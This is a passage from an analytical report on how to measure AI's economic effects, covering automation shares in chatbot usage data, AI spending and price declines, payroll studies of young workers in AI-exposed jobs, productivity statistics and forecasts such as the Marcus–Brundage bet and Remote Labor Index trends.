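Claude's users differ from typical workers. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of US employees. Anthropic says those occupations account for a similar share of Claude use. Only 12 percent of respondents were women, and women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. If more women started using Claude, the overall automation share could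 fall even if nobody changed how they worked.

The classification is also uncertain. Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat records assign too many conversations to generic activities common to many occupations. A request to improve a paragraph could come from a lawyer, a nurse or a student, and the text may not show which. These errors also affect other research, because the Stanford lab uses Anthropic's automation data to study young workers' employment.

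A more basic limit is that people may still check work that is counted as automation. Someone who asks Claude to make an email more casual has presumably read the first version, but Anthropic counts the exchange as automation. A programmer might give Claude Code one instruction, then spend an hour reviewing the result in another program. The conversation record would look the same if the programmer used the code without reading it.

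*The demand for frontier intelligence*, OpenAI's study of business users, found that requests to its most advanced reasoning models tripled in seven months. These are OpenAI's closest data to Anthropic's automation shares, but the two can't be combined because request counts measure demand for the models, not how much of a task the user handed over.

### How to measure unchecked delegation

How often people step in per completed task and how many results they accept without changes are more useful measures of delegation than how long agents run. Anthropic says that Claude can now work on its own for hours, but a slow agent runs longer than a fast one on the same task, and an agent that is stuck may run even longer.

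Surveys of managers are too vague to show how much real work is handed to AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the McKinsey survey that Benaich discusses, found that 40 percent of respondents at large organizations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. But an organization could be scaling up agents while its employees approve every step the agents take.

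A measure of unchecked work also needs an error rate, because people can trust AI too much. A company could estimate this rate by checking a random sample of the results its staff accepted unread. If it checked 100 and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 3 percent, since a 3 percent rate would produce a clean sample only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If staff delegated more work without checking it, that would be strong evidence of progress on that kind of work if the error rate stayed low and stable, but evidence of carelessness if the error rate rose.

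### Spending and revenue

Spending shows that a firm values AI enough to pay for it, which a yes-or-no survey can't show. In March 2026, the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked US firms what they had spent on AI in 2025 and planned to spend in 2026, including software, hardware, training and technical support. Planned spending was clearly higher. Orrell gives an average of about $2,000 per employee for 2026.

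If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, spending $2,000 on AI pays for itself if it saves 40 hours a year, or less than an hour a week. Firms could therefore plausibly spend this much even if they use AI lightly. Some of the money also goes to training and equipment, which firms pay for before they see any benefit, so spending can rise well before AI does much work.

Survey respondents can exaggerate their own AI use more easily than they can distort AI companies' revenue. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and accounted for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Both findings can be true if a minority of customers buys most of the AI.

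Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so it can understate growth in use when prices fall. If a company's revenue doubles while the price of the same service falls by half, its customers are using four times as much.

### Why cheaper AI spreads even if ability stands still

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year on average. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate, so the average is a poor predictor of the drop on any one test.

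Better algorithms explain part of the decline. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements make models three times more efficient each year. If the two estimates are comparable, the remaining factor of about four must have other causes, such as cheaper computing or competition between sellers.

A lower price can increase AI use without any gain in ability. Suppose an AI sorts customer emails well enough but costs 50 cents per email, while a clerk costs 40 cents. The company keeps the clerk. A year later, the same AI's price has fallen 13-fold, to less than 4 cents per email, and it takes over the work. An adoption survey would show a new user, but the AI's scores on capability benchmarks would be the same.

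Companies can also use cheaper AI to get better results. A company could now pay for 13 attempts, or for one attempt and several automated checks, at the old price of one attempt. The gain is smaller for office work that a professional has to review, because the review costs as much as before.

Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't mean that the best available model is getting cheaper to use. A company that moves to stronger models and longer tasks can spend more each year, even while the price of last year's ability falls sharply. Tracking both the price of a fixed level of ability and the price of using the best model helps to separate wider use of existing abilities from the use of new ones.

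### Use inside AI companies

Public data on AI use can trail the strongest models by months. The executive survey's answers date from November 2025 to January 2026, long before GPT-6 Astra. The Census Bureau publishes new figures every two weeks, but even an up-to-date survey of firms can cover only the models those firms can use. AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. The internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is one example.

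AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Heavy delegation is likely to appear first at these companies because their staff know the models well, can change the tools to suit their work, and often do work whose results a program can check. Their experience is therefore a leading indicator for software work, but a weaker one for occupations where customers, regulators or physical tasks limit how quickly work can be handed to AI.

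The share of code written by AI depends on what a company counts. One company might count every line an AI suggested, while another counts only finished changes that engineers accepted. AI may also write longer code than a person would, which raises its share without producing more useful software. An AI that writes 90 percent of the lines may still depend on an engineer who decided what to build and rejected earlier versions.

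Nor does a large share of code imply an equally large effect on research. If writing code takes a quarter of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the total time falls from 100 hours to 77.5:

75 + 25/10 = 77.5

The team works about 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, it would work only 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to save half of the team's time to double the team's pace, including time spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. METR's redacted study, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, therefore makes a much stronger claim than any figure for the share of code written by AI.

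Outsiders could check both kinds of claim if the companies gave them access. For code, an auditor could sample accepted changes from the company's records, find out whether a person or an AI wrote each one, and count the changes that engineers later removed or rewrote. For research, the company could randomly assign comparable projects to teams with either its newest model or an older one, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model each team used. Time saved would be easier to measure than the value of the discoveries, which might take years to become clear.

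The companies could also publish the date staff first used each model and its scores on standard tests at that point. Outsiders could then calculate how many months public models lag behind internal ones. Without those dates, a sudden improvement in public models could reflect either a recent advance or the release of a model that staff had already been using for months.

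## Reading employment, productivity and growth data

If AI did a large share of the economy's work, national statistics would eventually show it. They cover the whole economy instead of a sample of tasks, and no developer can train a model to score well on them. They also reflect what is left after people check, correct or throw away the AI's work. A large and lasting change in these statistics would therefore be stronger evidence of AI's effects than any test score.

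These statistics are also lagging indicators, meaning they move after the change one wants to detect. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes the usual order for a technology with many uses. Its abilities improve and its costs fall, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change later. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Collecting the data adds further delay. The newest payroll study ends in June 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

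### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker follows 12 US indicators for signs of an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. In the main scenario, machines replace workers so well that building more machines is enough to increase output, and growth becomes explosive. The idea comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six signs of an "economic singularity" in 2021 and concluded that it was not near.

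In May 2026, seven of the 12 indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence, Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported. By the July 1 update of *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the count was six, four and two:

| Rating | Indicators, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
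| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." To rate an indicator, it fits a trend to the data up to 2019, then simulates how the series might have moved had it stayed near its 2010 level. A value above at least 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95 percent counts as strong evidence. A value in the bottom 20 percent counts against it.

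If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 indicators would probably still reach "mild" or "strong" by chance (12 × 0.2 = 2.4). Six reached those ratings, but a series that was already rising before generative AI and kept rising also gets a high rating. The lab chose this rule because it treats a persistent trend as evidence. Both indicators rated "strong" are continuing long upward trends, so neither rating shows that AI changed anything.

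**Capital share** is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. Under explosive growth, it should approach 100 percent. It has kept rising, but economists have other explanations for the long rise, including companies' growing market power and the movement of production to countries with cheaper labor. One of the supply-chain measures is a more specific test. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up with owners of capital, added up across every supplier. That share would be 100 percent if machines could build more machines without any human work, but it has been flat or has fallen slightly.

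**Total factor productivity** is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital can't explain. If a bakery makes 3 percent more bread with the same staff and ovens, its total factor productivity has risen 3 percent. If AI were driving explosive growth, this measure should grow faster and faster, but the lab finds no break from recent levels. Even faster growth might not be due to AI. Carollo and colleagues report that US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

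Real gains could also be missing from the productivity figures. Suppose a firm has 10 of its 100 employees spend a year reorganizing its work around AI. Its measured productivity falls because it pays the same wages for less output, and the accounts largely ignore the value of the reorganization. The benefit appears years later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Soto and colleagues add that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI halves the price of a translation and customers buy the same number, a poor price adjustment can make translators' output seem to shrink.

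**Computing equipment.** Explosive growth would require far more computers, so their share of all business equipment should rise. That share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to its level in the early 2000s, when explosive growth did not follow. Rising prices may explain part of the recovery. The lab values equipment at current cost, so the surge in memory chip prices that Carollo and colleagues report raises the measured share even if firms own no more chips. Companies also build data centers in anticipation of demand, so the spending is better evidence of what they expect from AI than of what it has already done.

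AI investment also raises GDP directly, whether or not the AI is useful. Soto and colleagues estimate that software, data centers and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 through early 2026, although equipment imports offset much of this in some quarters. The estimate rests on strong assumptions because the US national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*.

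Comparing industries could give an earlier signal than the national totals. Soto and colleagues group industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information. But the differences between groups have been fairly steady over time, and they should have widened if AI were responsible.

### Why high capability can leave small traces

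Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a job ten times faster and a person does the other 20 percent at the old speed. The job then takes 28 percent of the original time:

0.20 + 0.80/10 = 0.28

The whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster (1/0.28). The result depends mainly on how much of the job the AI can do:

| Share of the job AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
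| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times |

In the first row, a tenfold improvement in the AI speeds up the job by only about a third. The statistics could therefore barely change after an enormous advance on benchmarks, but change a great deal after a modest advance on the last few tasks.

When workers get faster, their firm doesn't always produce more. A lawyer who drafts contracts 3.6 times faster closes no more deals if the other side still takes as long to negotiate. In a Danish survey, 85 percent of the chatbot users reported spending the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Those tasks may be useful but add little to what the firm sells.

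For the whole economy, economists often multiply the saving by the size of the affected work:

gain in productivity ≈ share of GDP × cost saving

If AI cuts costs by 30 percent on tasks worth 10 percent of GDP, the gain is about 3 percent of GDP (0.10 × 0.30). Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to miss among the economy's normal ups and downs.

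The economist Daron Acemoglu used this approach to forecast that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.7 percent in total over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The total comes from multiplying a 30 percent saving by the affected tasks' share of GDP, about 2.3 percent. Someone can therefore accept that AI is very good at certain tasks and still expect a tiny effect on productivity if they believe those tasks are a small part of the economy.

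*Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but a productivity boost of about 30 percent in two specific uses. The same arithmetic can reconcile these findings. A 30 percent boost cuts costs by about 23 percent, so if the two uses made up 1 percent of GDP, the national gain would be 0.23 percent.

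The formula works best for small changes to existing work. It leaves out new products and the possibility that AI speeds up research, which could raise growth in every industry. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a poor guide to a world in which AI makes many discoveries.

### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Employment data broken down by group can show effects that national totals hide. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could help with or do.

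Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89. There would be 110 if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the other three groups. The shortfall is 19 percent (1 − 89/110), up from 15 percent in July 2025.

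Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which would hurt beginners most.

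The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these results monthly in its Canaries Dashboard. In its sample, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in November 2022. If a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups, as in the August study, an 11 percent decline in employment among those exposed young workers would remove only about 0.5 percent of all jobs in the sample, which would be barely visible in a national employment figure.

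### Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

The payroll study describes a pattern and doesn't prove that AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rivals by comparing the most and least exposed groups of occupations again after adjusting for each one. This table uses firms with records back to 2018:

| Adjustment | Employment gap, ages 22–25 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
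| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Education | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Adjusting for jobs' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the results. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher rates could have been another explanation, but the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and depends mostly on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

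Remote work could hurt beginners if managers find it harder to train people they rarely see. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't easily do from home. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the different data the two studies used, and neither study settles it.

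Adjusting for education weakens the result most, cutting the gap in half and leaving a remainder that could be zero. But education and AI exposure are correlated. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent college graduates, so there are few jobs with similar education levels but different exposure to compare. If young graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies, the smaller gap is the better estimate. If AI is replacing what college teaches, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

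Pandemic hiring explains only part of the decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its earlier level. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so a correction in the technology industry can't be the main cause.

The strongest reason for caution is that the gap from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, with a 95 percent interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. ADP's sample also has more large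 firms than the economy as a whole. The payroll data probably reflect a real change for young workers at these firms, but the 19 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

Another large estimate depends on assuming that a past trend would have continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that the US has 31.9 million white-collar jobs instead of the 33.4 million predicted by the 2005 to 2019 trend, a gap of 1.5 million, or about 4.5 percent. A slowdown unrelated to AI of about two-thirds of a percentage point in annual growth after 2019 would account for the whole gap. The report's researchers also name interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

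### Studies that look for AI's effects directly

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether firms use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compare Danish workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with similar ones that didn't. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours.

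Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT's release, adopting chatbots had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even for daily users. Young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations, as in the US, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their young staff more than other firms did.

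The Danish records are good evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys AI and stops hiring graduates. They are weaker evidence against an effect on the whole market. If a marketing agency that uses AI takes clients from one that doesn't, the second agency may be the one that stops hiring. The records also end in December 2024, before agents could do much office work. A US study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite, with junior employment falling sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

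The Budget Lab at Yale asked whether the mix of occupations was changing. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable jobs should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and the lab's 2026 work again found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. These results are consistent with the payroll study, which also finds no widespread job losses. The Yale researchers use a monthly household survey that has too few young people in each occupation to detect a change limited to them.

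Other US studies also disagree, according to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using data through 2024, found that sectors more exposed to AI gained employment. A 2026 study by Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young workers right after ChatGPT's release, although part of that decline may have begun earlier.

The Brookings Institution review *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. That seems right about the cause of the gap in the payroll data, but the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, so a temporary shock becomes a less convincing explanation each year.

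### What executives report and expect

Executives may notice effects that are too small or too recent to appear in official statistics. Yotzov and colleagues, whose survey found that 78 percent of US firms were using AI, also asked executives what it had changed. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarizes the results from four countries. More than 90 percent of executives reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89 percent reported none on labor productivity. The estimated average productivity gain was 0.29 percent.

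They expect more in the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

The executives expect about two-thirds of the job reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which matches the pattern in the payroll data. Because they control hiring, their hiring forecast deserves more weight than their employees'. But the survey ended in January 2026, so few of them could have planned for later models.

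Self-reported productivity gains need a separate check. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that measured gains lagged behind the gains they perceived. A manager may notice that reports arrive sooner but not the extra hours someone spends correcting them. Measurements can also understate gains, because a firm's accounts may not record that the reports have improved.

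### Will AI spread slowly, like electricity?

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of capability will set off sudden economic effects. Developers first have to turn a new ability into a product, then firms have to adopt it and reorganize their work around it, and laws and professional rules have to adapt. People and institutions limit how fast these steps happen, however fast the models improve. The first nuclear test was a milestone because it was unmistakable and immediately changed the balance of power, whereas building AGI would have no comparable immediate effect on the economy.

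History mostly supports the view that powerful technologies take time to affect economic data. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but note that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. On this view, we should expect the 2026 statistics to show little effect, as they do, even if the models are extremely capable.

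The main counterargument is that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of its own installation, whereas a motor can't redesign the factory. The AI could read the same instructions, use the same software and answer the same emails as a new remote employee, so the firm would have to change very little. The firm could also run many copies without training each one. New companies could start with AI workers and take customers from older ones that were slow to change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects something close to this and predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

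Some evidence suggests that cost will push firms in this direction. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that some firms are already replacing labor with AI, at an implied saving of 20 to 25 times. Savings that large can quickly cover even an expensive reorganization. But according to the paper, these firm-level results don't imply that total demand for workers will fall, since firms may also need more people to deploy and maintain AI.

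AI that improves itself could also avoid the slow steps, because only a few AI companies would have to adopt it, and they already hand much of their work to AI. Capability could then rise very quickly while the rest of the economy stayed the same. Eventually the AI might be able to do the last few tasks in many jobs at once, which is where the largest gains are in the calculation above. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even if self-improvement produces a capable AI sooner, requirements such as medical licenses and building inspections could still delay its use.

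The Danish results fit the view that reorganizing work takes longer than adopting a tool. Chatbots spread among workers faster than any earlier technology, yet earnings and hours didn't move. However, chatbots in 2024 needed a person to make each request and use each answer. The case for rapid spread concerns AI that doesn't, and the agents that ran the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm were not yet good enough to test that case.

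The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of a job will still need a person. If a fifth of it does, firms have to redesign the work around that person, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the pace. If none of it does, comparisons with electricity are much less useful. In July 2026, hundreds of economists treated the second possibility as serious enough to plan for, signing an open letter which warned that AI could put many people out of work (ABC7 San Francisco, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). If AI replaces workers directly, the employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs should eventually fall, as well as the hiring of beginners. As of June 2026, the payroll data showed no such decline.

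## Combining the indicators and dating a shift

In 2026, AI's scores on tests of paid work rose steeply while most economic statistics barely moved. Anyone who weighs such results only after seeing them can support almost any conclusion by choosing which ones to emphasize. It is better to decide in advance what the indicators would have to show than to wait for one decisive test. Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be such a test, because of the "general" in AGI.

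### A tracking procedure

The procedure starts with a claim specific enough to disprove, such as "AI can complete most self-contained freelance projects to a client's standard."

1. Write down what each indicator would have to show if the claim were true, what would count against it, and how much help people may give the AI.
2. Record each reading with its date, the exact model, the version of the test, the harness, the budget and the scorer.
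3. Mark which indicators lead and which lag.
4. Review all the readings together on fixed dates, such as every three months, and keep the old estimates.

*AI and Its Consequences* gives a 90 percent chance that by the end of March 2027, METR's or another public evaluation will find AI agents succeeding at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. This forecast is specific enough to check, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon met it about a year early. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is harder to check, and it may be impossible to say whether it came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that it isn't entirely clear whether the term refers to a fairly broad range of capability.

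Whether a prediction counts as having come true can also depend on how much human help the AI had. *Hurtling through 2026* grades a prediction that AI would make a passable visual novel, a simple choose-your-own-adventure game, from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models judged that this had probably come true early, since an online store already sells games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most of those games took more human work than writing one paragraph.

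The same model can get very different results under different test conditions. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in ARC Prize's listing range from 17.5 to 99.9 percent, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. In September, Huxiu reported a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours for Astra. In November, after METR had added harder tasks, reports put it at about a working week. Earlier results can also change. Astra's Epoch Capabilities Index was 166 in earlier figures and about 169 in November, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The index probably changed because Epoch AI refits all the models together as new scores arrive.

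Test scores usually move first, followed by spending and use, then hiring, employment and productivity. Job postings help fill the gap between use and employment, because a firm can stop advertising jobs months before its headcount falls. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates how exposed US public companies are to AI agents from how closely their share prices move with weekly agent use. Job postings grew more slowly at companies that were one standard deviation more exposed, by 2.11 percent over the next six months and 3.20 percent over nine. The slowdown was concentrated in non-senior jobs, as in the payroll data. But share prices reflect investors' guesses about which firms agents will affect, and those firms may be hiring less for other reasons.

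Because of these lags, a fair comparison uses readings that reflect the same period. For example, the payroll study's June 2026 figures reflect hiring decisions from that spring, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent. They should therefore be compared with that score rather than the November score.

Fixed review dates prevent overreaction to news. In November 2026, US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4.03 percent, its lowest since January 2025. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) treats the payroll figure as ordinary monthly noise. Someone who revised an estimate after every headline could have moved it in both directions the day the report came out. Safety tests are the exception because they have to happen before a release rather than at the next quarterly review.

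### Two attempts to judge many tests together

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society listed tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades and compared Astra's results with them. The tests include the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it has to do the jobs people are paid to do. The list also included benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars.

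The comparison separates tests that Astra hasn't taken from tests it has failed, and Astra's results from those of other models. For the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers can't account for, the society could cite only earlier GPT models. The society also points out that neither Jensen Huang nor Greg Brockman specified a definition, test or threshold.

However, the comparison has no passing mark and no set weights for its tests. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but it can't make coffee because it has no body. Readers who consider physical skills essential will think AGI is much further away than readers who follow Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and leave those skills out. The society also chose its list after Astra's launch, when many of the results were already public.

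Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set their conditions in advance. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
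| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

The skeptic and the optimist who made the bet agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The bet's main strength is that they both committed to this standard before seeing the evidence. They also suggested a limit of about $1 million in computing and 10 person-weeks of effort per task, and ruled out using ten completely separate systems.

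An AI must complete eight of the ten tasks to meet the bet's threshold. Only six are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so it must also complete at least two of the four hardest. An AI that could do everything a competent professional does might complete only six and fall short. Eight successes would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but fewer would be only weak evidence against it.

The number of tasks and the deadline matter as much as the tasks themselves. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. But the forecast on a related Metaculus question was 96 percent that AI would accomplish more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030.

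A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide what counts as "engaging" or "Pulitzer-caliber". On September 3, 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may be out of date, because Hinchcliffe notes that in November Anthropic reported that a system of roughly 1,000 agents had converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The clarified version of the bet suggests testing an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof, such as the one OpenAI disclosed on the Navier–Stokes problem, can count as a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

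### When will AI complete half of the Remote Labor Index?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent in July 2026, or about eight months later. The date at which it reaches 50 percent depends on what someone assumes will stay constant:

| Trend | What stays constant | Time from July to 50% | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The score doubles every 3 months | 5 months | 40% |
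| Logistic | The odds of success grow 28% a month | 7 months | 34% |
| Straight line | The score rises 1.7 points a month | 21 months | 22% |

On the exponential trend, the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent was 2.66 doublings, at three months each. Reaching 50 percent takes another 1.66 doublings, or five months. The logistic trend is calculated the same way but from the odds, which rose from 1:39 to about 1:5.3 and have to reach 1:1. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the forecasts range from December 2026 to the spring of 2028.

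The Center for AI Safety also used a stronger harness and larger budgets in July, so some of the past growth may have been a one-time gain from a better setup, although harnesses could improve again. If Claude Fable 5 would have scored 10 percent in the old setup, the models alone would have doubled the score every four months, and the exponential trend would take about 6.6 months from July, instead of five, to reach 50 percent.

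On November 9, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3 percent, slightly above the exponential forecast and nearly double the straight-line one. The margin of error is about six points either way if all 240 projects counted. But the evidence for the faster curve comes from this one model. The other models in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent, and the best of those scores is almost exactly on the straight line.

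When refitted to the July and November scores, all three curves reach 50 percent in December 2026, but they would soon diverge again. The actual date depends on when companies release better models, because scores jump when they do. Hinchcliffe warns against projecting the doubling far ahead because the score has a maximum, and the exponential trend would pass 100 percent around March 2027.

### How much several good results should count

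Several good results are less convincing if they all measure the same thing. Suppose someone gives the claim "AI can handle most of an accounts office's routine work" a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Three good test results then arrive. Each is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each triples the odds.

If the starting odds are 1 to 4 and three independent results each triple them, the odds become 27 to 4 (1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3), a probability of 87 percent. If the second and third results only repeat the first, the odds triple once, to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. Most real cases are in between. For example, if the second and third results each raised the odds by half, the probability would be 63 percent.

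Most launch tables contain overlapping results. The Fable 5.2 table has two agentic coding benchmarks, and a model that is good at one will probably be good at the other. Readers can check whether one problem could explain all the good results. For example, training on similar tasks or using an unusually generous harness could raise several scores together. A test with human judges, a trial by an employer and a record of errors in real use share fewer weaknesses.

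The estimate must also include results that count against the claim. If a result is three times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, it cuts the odds from 27:4 to 9:4 and the probability from 87 to 69 percent. The factor of three is a judgment, so anyone using this method should choose the factors before seeing the results.

### The readings in late 2026

| Indicator family | About a year earlier | Latest reading | Strongest conclusion allowed |
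|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | GPT-5: index of 150, AGI score of 57% | Fable 5.2: index of about 174; no new AGI score | The best models are far better across many benchmarks, but this doesn't show whether they have fixed GPT-5's zero for memory storage |
| Paid projects | Remote Labor Index: 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | With a strong setup, AI can complete about two in five of these freelance projects |
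| Long tasks | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours 20 minutes | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week | AI succeeds about half the time on checkable software tasks that would take a newcomer a week |
| Connected work | AutomationBench: below 10% (April 2026; no earlier reading) | 53.9% (November 2026) | The best agent completes about half of these business workflows |
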